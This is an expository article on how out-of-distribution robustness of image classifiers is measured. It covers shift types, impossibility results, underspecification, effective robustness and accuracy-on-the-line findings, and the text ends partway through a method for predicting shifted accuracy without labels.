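# Measuring out-of-distribution robustness: why calibration, adversarial, corruption and invariance measures disagree

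## Why out-of-distribution robustness cannot be measured without a proxy

Out-of-distribution robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep working on data unlike the data it learned from. Most research on it concerns classifiers, programs that take an input x, such as a photograph, and output a label y, such as "cow". Engineers fit a classifier to labelled examples, called the training data, and then test it on other examples they held back. This test is a good guide to how the classifier will perform in use, as long as later inputs come from the same source. Often they don't, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or a company takes a model trained on data from American users to another country.

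Researchers usually describe data with a probability distribution P(x, y), which gives the frequency of every combination of input x and label y. Data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different one with the same classes. The difference between the two distributions is called a distribution shift. Training data often come from several sources, such as five hospitals or a dozen camera sites, each with its own distribution. Each source is called an environment, or domain.

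*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines the OOD problem as one in which the training and test distributions are not equal. This condition is so weak that it covers both a set of slightly brighter photographs and a world in which every label has flipped. No test can cover all of that, so researchers measure a proxy, a quantity available now that stands in for performance on unknown later data. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) compares the main proxies on 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets and calls OOD generalisation "a generally ill-posed problem", meaning that the available information does not determine an answer. This claim is stronger than saying that the measurement is difficult or expensive, and it needs an argument.

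### Three kinds of shift

A joint distribution P(x, y) can be factored as P(x) · P(y | x) or as P(y) · P(x | y). The standard names for distribution shifts indicate which factor changes and which stays fixed.

- **Covariate shift**: the inputs P(x) change, while the label that belongs to a given input, P(y | x), stays the same. A classifier trained on photographs of animals meets drawings of the same animals.
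- **Label shift**: the class frequencies P(y) change, while the look of each class, P(x | y), stays the same. A wildlife camera moves from a region where half the animals are cows to one where a twentieth are, and the cows look as they always did.
- **Concept shift**: P(y | x) itself changes, so that the same image should now get a different label. A clinic lowers the threshold at which its doctors call a mole suspicious, and a photograph that used to count as harmless no longer does.

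Papers use the names of these shifts differently. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025), for example, uses "concept shift" to mean that a label's images change in appearance over time, which is a change in P(x | y). Zhao (2026), in the deep-learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats the names as diagnostic language and warns against naming a shift without checking whether the part that should be stable is stable.

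### Cows, camels and two futures

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) contains the standard thought experiment about a model failing under distribution shift. Most photographs of cows show green pastures, and most photographs of camels show deserts. A network trained on them learns to tell green from beige, and then fails on cows standing on a beach. The background is a spurious feature because its relation to the label changes between environments. In the thought experiment, 80% of the cows are on grass in one collection of photographs and 90% in another.

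The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose each photograph has two usable features, the shape of the animal and the background. Shape agrees with the label 85% of the time everywhere, since some animals are far away or half hidden. Background agrees with the label 99% of the time in collection 1 and 85% of the time in collection 2. The collections are the same size, so background agrees with the label 92% of the time in the pooled data. Classifier B uses only the background, and classifier S uses only the shape.

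We can compare two possible futures. In the *swapped future*, the photographs come from a place where cattle graze on dry land and camels live in green parks, and background agrees with the label only 10% of the time. In the *blur future*, backgrounds are as informative as in the pooled data, but a low-quality lens blurs the animals, so shape agrees with the label only 60% of the time.

| Accuracy | Collection 1 | Collection 2 | Pooled | Swapped future | Blur future |
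|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 99% | 85% | 92% | 10% | 92% |
| S (shape) | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% | 60% |

S is the robust classifier if the swapped future arrives, and B is if the blur future arrives. Both futures are compatible with everything in the two collections. A million more photographs from the same collections would make the 99% and 85% figures more precise, but would not help decide which future to expect.

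A classifier that uses both shape and background has the same problem. When the two features disagree, it has to follow one of them, and the better choice is shape in the swapped future and background in the blur future. Naming the type of shift does little to resolve this, because the name depends on which features we consider. Given only the background, the swapped future is a concept shift, because "green" now mostly means camel. Given the whole photograph, it is closer to a covariate shift, because a cow in a desert was always a cow and such pictures have merely become common.

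### The general argument

The example has only two futures. The general case follows from four premises.

1. Labelled data exist for some inputs only. Call the inputs that never occur in them the unobserved region.
2. If nothing restricts the target distribution (the one the classifier will meet in use), it may place any share of its inputs in the unobserved region, even all of them.
3. If nothing restricts the target labels either, the labels in that region can be anything at all without contradicting a single training example.
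4. For any given classifier, there is therefore a target whose inputs all lie in the unobserved region and whose labels are all the opposite of the classifier's outputs.

The classifier scores 0% on that target. Since this holds for every classifier, no measurement on existing data can establish a nonzero lower bound for performance on an unrestricted target.

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives a concrete example of Premise 3. A network learns to tell cats from dogs on images whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. Two rules fit the training data equally well. The first is to name the animal shown, and the second is to name the animal shown if the pixel is red and give the opposite answer otherwise. A network can represent the second rule almost as easily as the first, but the two rules give opposite answers on an image whose top-left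 pixel is yellow.

The conclusion holds even when the labels are fixed before training, which addresses another possible objection to Premise 4, that it unfairly chooses the labels to defeat a given classifier. Zhao gives a short proof using two targets that agree on everything observed and have opposite labels in the unobserved region. The training data are the same under both, so a learner that sees only those data must return the same classifier for both. With two classes, that classifier's error rates on the two targets within the region add up to 100%, so it gets at least half the region wrong on at least one of them.

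More data from the training distribution does not make up for the inputs that distribution leaves out. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) contains two theorems on this point. If every possible input has some chance of appearing in training, a finite sample is enough to learn the true rule from a finite set of candidates, whichever rule that is. If some inputs have no chance of appearing, there are cases in which every learner fails for some true rule, however large the sample.

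### What a look at the target can add

An engineer may have more to go on than the training set. A hospital that is about to adopt a model can supply its own scans, though without diagnoses. Learning from labelled data of one distribution (the source) and unlabelled inputs of another (the target) is called domain adaptation, and Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked which assumptions make it succeed. They examined three that other researchers had relied on:

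- covariate shift, meaning that P(y | x) is the same in source and target;
- closeness, meaning that the classifiers under consideration can barely tell the source inputs from the target inputs;
- a good joint classifier, meaning that some single classifier under consideration has low error on both.

Their simplest counterexample uses points on a line. The source points are the odd multiples of a small number ξ, all labelled 0, and the target points are the even multiples, all labelled 1. The classifiers are thresholds, which output 1 below a cut-off and 0 above it. Covariate shift holds trivially, because no point occurs in both distributions and so none has two labels. Closeness also holds, because the points interleave and the distance between the distributions is only ξ. Yet the threshold that makes no errors on the source is wrong on at least a fraction 1 − ξ of the target.

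The proof leaves the target labels open, so they might be all 1 or all 0. The learner's data are the same in both cases, and the two error rates of any classifier it returns add up to 1. So for every learner and sample size, some labelling of the target gives an error of at least one half with probability at least one half, even though covariate shift and closeness both hold. A similar construction shows that covariate shift and a good joint classifier are not enough either. By an earlier result, closeness and a good joint classifier are enough together, without covariate shift.

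*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows that the number of examples a learner needs grows without bound as the number of possible inputs grows, even when a small, known class contains a classifier with no errors on the target. According to the restatement in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), this holds even when classifiers in that class cannot be used to distinguish the two input distributions at all.

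These worst-case results, which use distributions constructed for the purpose, rule out a guarantee based on covariate shift and closeness alone. They do not show that adaptation fails in practice, and Ben-David and colleagues write that it clearly works. A guarantee also requires the assumption that some classifier is good on both distributions. Because this assumption concerns target labels, nobody can verify it until those labels arrive, and by then robustness can largely be measured directly.

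### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) give evidence in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that ordinary neural networks have the same problem. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different classifiers that do about equally well on held-out ID data. Those classifiers may behave very differently on other data, and ID accuracy gives no basis for choosing among them.

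The smallest example is a model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. Data from that phase determine only this difference, so many pairs of β and D fit the early data equally well, but their forecasts of the peak differ by orders of magnitude.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used network, on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets arbitrary details of training such as the starting weights. On ordinary ImageNet test images, their mean accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. The researchers then tested them on ImageNet-C, which adds artificial damage to the same test images. On heavily pixelated images, mean accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation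 was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. The standard deviation was 0.7 points under heavy motion blur and 0.3 under changed brightness.

The copies that did slightly better on ordinary images showed only a weak tendency, if any, to do better on other images, as measured by Spearman's rank correlation. This compares the order in which two measures rank the same models, ignoring the size of the gaps between them. It is 1 if the orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if one order doesn't help predict the other. Between ordinary and damaged images the correlations were weak, and every confidence interval included zero. On ObjectNet, a set of new photographs that show familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, the correlation with ordinary accuracy was 0.22, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.47. Copies of a larger network with much more pre-training,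 BiT, also varied more on altered images. Across thirty copies, the standard deviation was 0.09 points on ordinary images and 1.9 points on images with altered contrast.

On ObjectNet, the ResNet copies had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, so the seed matters a great deal under severe artificial corruption but much less under this natural shift. The experiment shows that real networks with equal ID accuracy can have unequal OOD accuracy, even when no adversary chooses the labels. It doesn't show whether ID accuracy separates good models from bad ones when they differ by ten or twenty points, because all 50 models had almost equal ID accuracy, and any correlation with ID accuracy is likely to look weak over such a narrow range.

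The same goes for properties other than accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues took two networks from a set of ten that detect eye disease in diabetics, again identical except for the random seed, and compared how well their predicted probabilities matched the observed frequencies. The two networks' calibration was nearly identical on the four camera types in the training data but visibly different on a fifth.

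In the cows and camels example, B beats S on the pooled data, 92% to 85%, so ordinary training picks B every time. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, meaning that the classifier with the best ID accuracy has to use the spurious feature. A real case is a skin-cancer network that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. If shape agreed with the label 92% of the time instead of 85%, B and S would tie on the pooled data, and the seed might decide which one training produced. The problem would then be underspecification, because the data would favour neither classifier.

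### "But real shifts are not arbitrary"

An obvious objection is that labels don't change arbitrarily in practice. Shifts have causes, such as weather, new equipment or a different clientele, and cows in a desert are still shaped like cows. Models often generalise to new conditions, so on this view an argument that seems to rule this out must be about a kind of robustness nobody wants.

The reply is right, and Aaronson and colleagues have proved a version of it. Suppose the true rule depends on at most k of the n features of an input, and consider only learned rules that do the same. Let d measure how complicated rules on k features can be. Then, with about (d + k log n)/ε training examples, up to logarithmic factors, there is a high probability that every such rule that fits them all has an error rate of at most ε. This holds on the training distribution and on every other distribution that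 matches it on the features that the true rule and the learned rule use, however the other features change. A yellow pixel is then harmless to a rule that depends only on the animal. This condition is much more realistic than the closeness that Ben-David and colleagues require, which changing a single pixel can violate completely.

This is still a condition, and in the cows and camels example it is met in the blur future but not in the swapped one. If only rules that use one feature are allowed, the version of the theorem for imperfect rules requires the two distributions to match on the feature used by the learned rule and the feature used by the rule with the lowest total error over both distributions. Ordinary training returns B. In the blur future, B is also the best rule overall and backgrounds are distributed as before, so the theorem bounds the error at about 24% (the actual figure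 is 8%). In the swapped future, the best rule overall is S, so shape and background would have to occur together as they did in training. They don't, so the bound no longer applies, and B is wrong 90% of the time. An engineer who has only the two collections cannot tell which of these futures to expect.

Measurement therefore still needs a proxy, because the objection only replaces "all distributions" with "distributions of a certain kind". The training data are compatible with many choices of kind, so the choice has to come from knowledge or guesswork about the world. Yu and colleagues accordingly hold that any work on OOD generalisation must make assumptions about the type and degree of shift. It is useful in practice to state these assumptions openly, because an engineer who tacitly expects new backgrounds and another who tacitly expects bad lenses will rank B and S in opposite orders,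 even though both have sound measurements.

### Robustness over a stated set of distributions

One formula makes the assumption visible. Let U be the set of distributions that someone regards as possible. The worst-case risk of a classifier f is

worst-case risk of f over U = the maximum, over all Q in U, of the probability that f(x) ≠ y when (x, y) comes from Q.

Risk here is the error rate, one minus accuracy. If U contains only the training distribution, the formula gives the ordinary ID error. If U contains every distribution, the result is 100% for every classifier, which restates the argument from the four premises. The useful choices of U lie between these extremes. S has the lower error if U contains only the swapped future, and B does if U contains only the blur future. If U contains both, S is again better, with a worst-case error of 40% against 90% for B. Arjovsky and colleagues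 use the same formula with U as the set of all environments, seen and unseen. Data from the training environments alone is not enough to compute that maximum, as *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) notes, so even this definition of the goal needs a proxy in practice.

For corruption robustness, U is a fixed list of artificial changes to the test images, such as noise, blur or snow, with the labels unchanged. The blur future is in U if the list includes that kind of blur. The swapped future is not, because adding noise to a photograph of a cow in a meadow does not move the cow to a desert. The usual corruption score averages over the list, which is more lenient than taking the maximum.

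In adversarial robustness, U contains every distribution that results from changing each test image by no more than a small fixed amount, again with the labels kept. The worst case is literal here, because an attack algorithm searches for the most damaging change to each image. U is enormous, but it excludes new backgrounds, which far exceed the limit, and usually heavy blur as well.

Invariance measures assume a different kind of set of futures. Arjovsky and colleagues allow any intervention on the inputs (one of their examples fixes a feature at a million), provided that the process that produces the label stays the same and its noise stays within a finite range. For the cows and camels, this means that backgrounds may change in any way as long as the relation between shape and label holds. The set therefore includes the swapped future but not the blur future, since blur weakens that relation.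 Invariance measures also require the spurious relation to vary between the training environments, as *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) spells out. Here, the background can be identified as spurious because its agreement with the label drops from 99% in one collection to 85% in the other. If it had agreed with the label 92% of the time in both, it would have looked just as stable as shape.

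Calibration differs in kind from these measures because it involves no set U. A classifier is calibrated under a given distribution if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Anyone who uses calibration to measure OOD robustness still has to choose the distribution on which to check it. Calibration also does not imply accuracy. A program that tosses a fair coin between "cow" and "camel", and attaches a confidence of 50% to every answer, is right half the time in both collections and in both futures. This program is useless as a classifier, but it is perfectly calibrated under every possible shift.

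## Accuracy on familiar data as the baseline every other measure must beat

The easiest proxy for OOD performance to measure is ordinary test accuracy. An engineer scores each model on held-out data from the training distribution, picks the best one and hopes the ranking holds on other data. In the cows and camels example, B scores 92% and S 85%, so the engineer would pick B. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 networks were too alike in ID accuracy to test whether the ranking holds. Other researchers have compared hundreds or thousands of models with a much wider range of ID accuracy, and on many shifts they found that it predicts OOD accuracy almost perfectly. Any other measure of robustness therefore has to provide information that ID accuracy doesn't.

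### Separating robustness from accuracy

Suppose one model gets 80% of ordinary test images right and 75% of shifted ones, while another gets 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on both sets, but it loses 14 points under the shift and the first loses only 5. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* and call the first model more robust. They treat ID accuracy as a confounder because models that are good at recognising ordinary photographs tend to be good at recognising unusual ones too. A new training method that raises OOD accuracy by two points may therefore have produced a better classifier with no special resistance to the shift.

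Comparing the two drops does not solve the problem, because the normal size of a drop depends on how accurate the model is. Taori and colleagues therefore compare each model with what is usual at its own level of ID accuracy. Write acc₁(f) for the accuracy of model f on the ordinary test set and acc₂(f) for its accuracy on the shifted one. The researchers plot both numbers for a group of standard models, which had no special robustness training, and fit a curve β through the points. β(x) is then the shifted accuracy to expect from a standard model with ordinary accuracy x, and the effective robustness of f is its height above the curve:

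effective robustness of f = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

The two models in the example can be scored against a real curve. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) fitted one to 50 ImageNet classifiers for ImageNetV2, a second test set whose makers repeated the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. On that curve, an ordinary accuracy of 80% corresponds to 68.7% on ImageNetV2, and 90% corresponds to 81.7%. If the shift in the example were ImageNetV2, the first model would have an effective robustness of +6.3 points and the second −5.7. The usual drop is 11.3 points at 80% but only 8.3 at 90%, so ranking models by raw drop would favour those with higher ordinary accuracy.

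Effective robustness has a weakness of its own, which is that a method can raise it by making a model worse. Take a standard model with 76% ordinary accuracy, which on the same curve has 64.0% on ImageNetV2. Suppose a robustness method turns it into a model with 60% and 55%. The curve gives 47.2% for an ordinary accuracy of 60%, so effective robustness has risen from zero to +7.8 points, although the new model makes more mistakes on both test sets. To catch such cases, Taori and colleagues add a second measure, relative robustness, which compares the treated model f′ directly with the untreated model f it came from:

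relative robustness of f′ = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Here it is −9.0 points. Relative robustness alone would not be enough either. If the engineer replaces the 76% model with a larger standard model that scores 80%, shifted accuracy rises by 4.7 points but effective robustness stays at zero, because the larger model has only moved along the curve. Taori and colleagues count a robustness method as useful if both numbers are positive.

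Neither number replaces OOD accuracy for choosing a model. If all future inputs come from the shifted source, a model with 76% OOD accuracy is still better than one with 75%. Researchers use effective robustness to test whether a method helps with the shift in particular, and the result depends on which models count as standard. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) makes a similar adjustment for language models. It removes the effect of in-domain performance before correlating scores on two OOD test sets, because stronger models would otherwise do better on both and create a correlation that is weak evidence of generalisation.

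### 204 models under 213 conditions

Taori and colleagues applied these measures to 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 test settings, which took about a billion predictions. They list 78 standard models, 86 with a robustness method such as adversarial training or unusual data augmentation, and 30 trained on far more data than the usual ImageNet training set. These counts add up to 194, not 204. Some settings were natural shifts, made of unmodified images from another source. The rest were synthetic shifts, made by altering existing test images with 38 kinds of corruption, a change of artistic style or an adversarial attack.

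Four of the natural shifts came from a different way of collecting images: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and two sets of still frames from videos. The researchers fitted a straight line to the standard models on each, after stretching both axes near 0% and 100%. The share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, r², was 1.00 on ImageNetV2 and 0.95 on ObjectNet. It was 0.95 on one set of video frames and 0.83 on the other, YTBB-Robust, whose categories match those of ImageNet poorly. People recognise the images in ImageNetV2 about as well as those in the original test set, so bad labels alone do not explain the models' lower accuracy there.

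Most of the robustness methods left models on or near these lines. Taori and colleagues then checked whether models that did well on synthetic shifts also did well on natural ones. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated at 0.24 with effective robustness under image corruptions and at −0.05 with effective robustness under attacks. Several models did very well on the synthetic tests but gained little or nothing on ImageNetV2's new photographs. Some single corruptions, such as changed brightness or Gaussian blur, were better predictors than the average over all corruptions, but models trained on either of these two did not gain much on the new photographs either.

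A weak correlation is hard to avoid on ImageNetV2 because nearly every model lies close to the line, which leaves little effective robustness to predict. It is safer to conclude only that no method in the collection achieved much effective robustness on ImageNetV2, however well it did on corruptions or attacks.

More training data was the main exception. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points on the dataset shifts, and several trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. The gains were small and irregular. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images, about 300 times the usual number, had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. Taori and colleagues also trained models on parts of ImageNet, with as little as a thirty-second of the images or an eighth of the classes. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change. Quantity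 alone therefore does not seem to help, at least below the size of ImageNet, and they suggest that the variety or quality of the labels may matter.

Adversarially trained models were an exception on video, where shifted accuracy is a model's accuracy on the worst frame in the neighbourhood of a chosen frame. A model therefore scores lower if its answer changes as the camera moves. The adversarially trained models were on average 6.7 points above the line on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust, so their answers changed less than their low accuracy would suggest. But their relative robustness was negative. Among ResNet-50 models, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the worst frames by an average of 8.5 points on the first set and 0.7 on the second.

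Adversarial training did better on ImageNet-R, which contains sculptures, paintings and other renditions of the ImageNet classes. One adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than its counterpart without adversarial training. DeepAugment combined with AugMix, a data-augmentation method, gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points, and extra training data gave up to 29.1. The measured benefit of adversarial training therefore depends on the natural shift, even with ID accuracy held fixed.

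The baseline can also change shape. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance (0.5%) on it, while above that level each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues therefore had to fit two lines that meet at ResNet-50's accuracy. Fitting one line to both groups would make a bend caused by the selection of photographs look like robustness.

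### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) examined how far the pattern extends beyond ImageNet, using more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression and nearest neighbours to convolutional networks and vision transformers. The table shows some of its fits. CIFAR-10 contains small images in ten classes, FMoW contains satellite images, and iWildCam contains photographs from wildlife cameras.

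| Training data | What differs in the shifted test set | R² of the line | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New images collected in the same way (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images from another collection (CINIC-10) | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | New images collected in the same way (ImageNetV2) | 0.996 | 219 |
| YCB-Objects | Lighting and texture of rendered objects | 0.975 | 39 |
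| FMoW | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | New camera sites | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New camera sites | 0.536 | 63 |

The fits use the probit scale. The probit of an accuracy p is the number z for which a standard normal variable falls below z with probability p. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so the step from 84% to 97.7% counts as much as the step from 50% to 84%. Probits have no upper or lower limit, so they can follow a sloping straight line indefinitely, unlike percentages, which stop at 0 and 100. Miller and colleagues found that the lines fit much more precisely on this scale.

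On CIFAR-10, changing the model size, regularisation strength, stopping point or share of training images used (from 1% to 80%) moved models along the line but hardly off it, and R² stayed at 0.99. Models pretrained on ImageNet also stayed on the line for CIFAR-10.2 and FMoW, but followed a different one on iWildCam. ImageNet models with no training on CIFAR-10 had a smaller accuracy gap between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 than the line implies, which suggests that part of the usual drop comes from fitting the peculiarities of the ID data.

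This regularity is surprising given the older theory. Bounds like those of Ben-David and others use a distance between the distributions to limit the gap between ID and OOD accuracy. They allow a wide range of OOD accuracies for each ID accuracy and don't imply that models' accuracies will fall along a line.

### A Gaussian model of the line

Miller and colleagues offer a small mathematical model in which a line has to appear. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the inputs of each class form a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, with its centre at yμ and a standard deviation of σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ outputs the sign of θ·x. It is right whenever y(θ·x) is positive. This quantity is normally distributed with mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, so

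probit(ID accuracy) = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖).

Now shift the distribution. Multiply the centre μ by a, add a step of length b in a random direction Δ, and multiply the spread by c. The same calculation gives

probit(OOD accuracy) = (a/c) · probit(ID accuracy) + b(θ·Δ) / (cσ‖θ‖).

The first term is a straight line with slope a/c, the same for every classifier. The second term scatters the classifiers around that line. But a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, so θ·Δ/‖θ‖ is only about 1/√d. With probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier's distance from the line is at most (b/cσ) · √(2 log(2/δ)/d), a bound that shrinks to zero as d grows.

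The theorem explains why the relationship is linear better than it explains the size of the drop. Its line has no intercept, while the one that Baek and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2 has an intercept of −0.31. The theorem is mainly useful for showing which assumptions produce a line. The direction of the shift must be independent of the classifiers. An attacker who chooses Δ after inspecting them violates this assumption, and pretraining data may also violate it if they contain information about the shift. The clouds must also keep the same shape, although their scale can change. If the original clouds are stretched in some directions, adding equal noise in all directions changes their shape, and the relationship is no longer linear.

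Miller and colleagues tested the last prediction on CIFAR-10, where Gaussian noise was one of the corruptions with the worst fit. R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93 when they replaced noise of equal strength in all directions with noise that had the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images. This is good evidence that the shape of the noise matters, even though real images are not distributed like two round clouds.

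ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy poorly on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from breast-cancer patients. The shifted test set comes from a hospital absent from the training data, where staining and imaging differ. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove this spread, and pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. Strong data augmentation reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

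### Lines that bend or slope downwards

When ID accuracy doesn't predict OOD accuracy, an engineer who picks the model with the best ID accuracy loses little on average. A negative correlation is worse, because the same rule then tends to pick the model with the worst OOD accuracy. For example, the B classifier beats S by seven points on the pooled data but loses to it by 75 in the swapped future. Researchers have found several ways that real training can produce the same pattern.

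Wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can make the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy negative. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) took a version of FMoW in which geographic region correlates with the label, replaced labels with wrong ones at a rate of 0.5, and trained more than 400 networks. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. The correlation was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker when early stopping, regularisation or a smaller network prevented a perfect fit to the noisy labels. On coloured digits, the correlation was also positive at low rates of label noise and negative at high rates.

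The mechanism is memorisation of wrong labels. A useful feature, such as the shape of a digit, doesn't distinguish a mislabelled 3 from a correctly labelled one, so a network that must reproduce the error has to put weight on other features of the image. Sanyal and colleagues use the term "nuisance features" for those with no bearing on the true label. A little weight on each does limited harm on ID data, but a shift that alters many of them at once can change the prediction.

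They prove this for a linear classifier. Suppose it uses K nuisance features, with weights between τ and M in size, and the shift pushes these features against their weights. Let γ be the average strength of the push, weighted by those weights, and let σ describe its random variation. An input that the classifier correctly labels as positive, with a score of at most C, then gets the wrong label after the shift with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

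Γ = K(τγ − C/K)² / (2σ²M²),

provided that C is no larger than Kτγ. Each extra nuisance feature raises Γ. In simulations with one useful feature and 299 nuisance features, more training data improved ID accuracy and, when some labels were wrong, lowered OOD accuracy, because there were more errors to memorise. Collecting more data of the same quality would therefore make the problem worse.

This theorem and the Gaussian one assume different directions for the shift. Miller and colleagues draw it at random, so that it is nearly at right angles to every classifier, while Sanyal and colleagues require it to point against the classifier's weights. In their simulations, the correlation with noisy labels was negative when the angle between the shift and the direct opposite of the weights was below 45 degrees, and became more positive as the angle approached 90. Which case a real shift resembles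 has to be determined empirically. The FMoW experiment shows that the effect can occur in practice, but it is weaker evidence of how often it does, because half the labels were noisy, far more than most people would tolerate in a dataset.

Spurious features can bend the line without any deliberate label noise. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, studied data with a majority group and a minority group, such as cats and dogs where most cats are indoors and most dogs outdoors. The training distribution was 90% majority and the shifted one was half and half, so that

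ID accuracy = 0.9 × majority accuracy + 0.1 × minority accuracy,

OOD accuracy = 0.5 × majority accuracy + 0.5 × minority accuracy.

Liang and colleagues trained 500 models on each dataset. When they plotted majority accuracy against minority accuracy, the points formed a crescent. The points still curved on probit axes whenever a spurious feature was present, but fell on a straight line when there was none, in agreement with Miller and colleagues. Liang and colleagues also varied the strength of the spurious correlation while keeping the number of images and the group sizes fixed, and the points curved more as the correlation grew stronger. Three training methods intended for distribution shift, including invariant risk minimisation, produced the same crescent.

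On part of the crescent, models that do better on the majority do worse on the minority. In a made-up example, majority accuracy rises from 90% to 95% while minority accuracy falls from 60% to 50%. ID accuracy then rises from 87% to 90.5%, but OOD accuracy falls from 75% to 72.5%. An engineer who tracks only ID accuracy would record an improvement and miss the OOD decline.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Oh and colleagues looked directly for negative correlations. Wenzel and colleagues had plotted ID against OOD accuracy and found rising lines, vertical lines, flat lines or no trend, but no falling lines. Teney and colleagues returned to Camelyon17 with ten pretrained networks. They retrained only the last layer of each, using ten random seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which produced a thousand classifiers.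 For most of the networks, longer training raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy. They then used a method that trains 24 classifiers at once and penalises them for relying on the same features. This produced a much wider spread of accuracies, in which OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell as ID accuracy rose further.

They also reproduced the earlier result by keeping only the classifiers with ten passes and plotting all ten networks together. The points then formed a vertical column instead of falling trends, because differences between the networks hid the trade-off within each one. They found negative correlations of varying strength in four of five further datasets. One of them was Waterbirds, where the background indicates the type of bird in most training images.

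The Camelyon17 trend among ordinarily trained classifiers covers a narrow range of ID accuracy. The clearest evidence comes from classifiers that nobody would have trained without the diversity penalty. These classifiers still matter for model selection, because they had better OOD accuracy and selecting by ID accuracy would have discarded them. Teney and colleagues call the cause misspecification, which is the same as what D'Amour and colleagues call structural failure.

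### What a rising line reveals about the test set

Miller and colleagues found many rising lines, but the count depends on which test sets researchers have built, so it doesn't show that lines are the rule and these cases the exception. For the cows and camels, B's accuracy on any test set equals the share of photographs in which the background agrees with the label, while S gets 85% as long as the animals are clearly visible. B will therefore beat S on every test set with clearly visible animals where backgrounds agree more than 85% of the time. A benchmark with 90% agreement would show a rising relation between ID and OOD accuracy because its backgrounds still help, which would make it the wrong benchmark for exposing models that rely on backgrounds.

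Many common benchmarks have this limitation. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a benchmark for spurious correlations, points out that the FMoW test images come from later years and do not reverse the correlations in the training data. Miller and colleagues found a nearly perfect line on several datasets, including FMoW. The FMoW result is good evidence about satellite images from later years, but very weak evidence about what would happen if the link between region and land use were reversed.

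A rising line does not prove that a benchmark is bad, since models may ignore the spurious feature, or the shift may not involve spurious features at all. ImageNetV2 was meant to repeat the collection of ImageNet, so one would hope to see a rising line there. Someone who wants to know whether ID accuracy is a safe guide for a particular use has to work out which correlations that use might break, then find a test set that breaks them.

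### Predicting OOD accuracy without labels

Predicting OOD accuracy from a line requires knowing its slope and intercept. Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate these for neural networks without labelled OOD data. They used agreement, the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, which can be measured without labels. When they plotted the OOD agreement of many pairs of networks against their ID agreement, on probit axes, the points fell on a line wherever accuracy did, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. On Camelyon17, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line (R² of 0.26 and 0.23).

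The simpler of their two prediction methods, ALine-S, has four steps:

1. Collect several networks trained on the same data.
2. For every pair, count the agreement on ID inputs and on unlabelled OOD inputs.
3. Convert both to probits and fit a line.
4. Put a network's ID accuracy into the equation of that line and read off its OOD accuracy.

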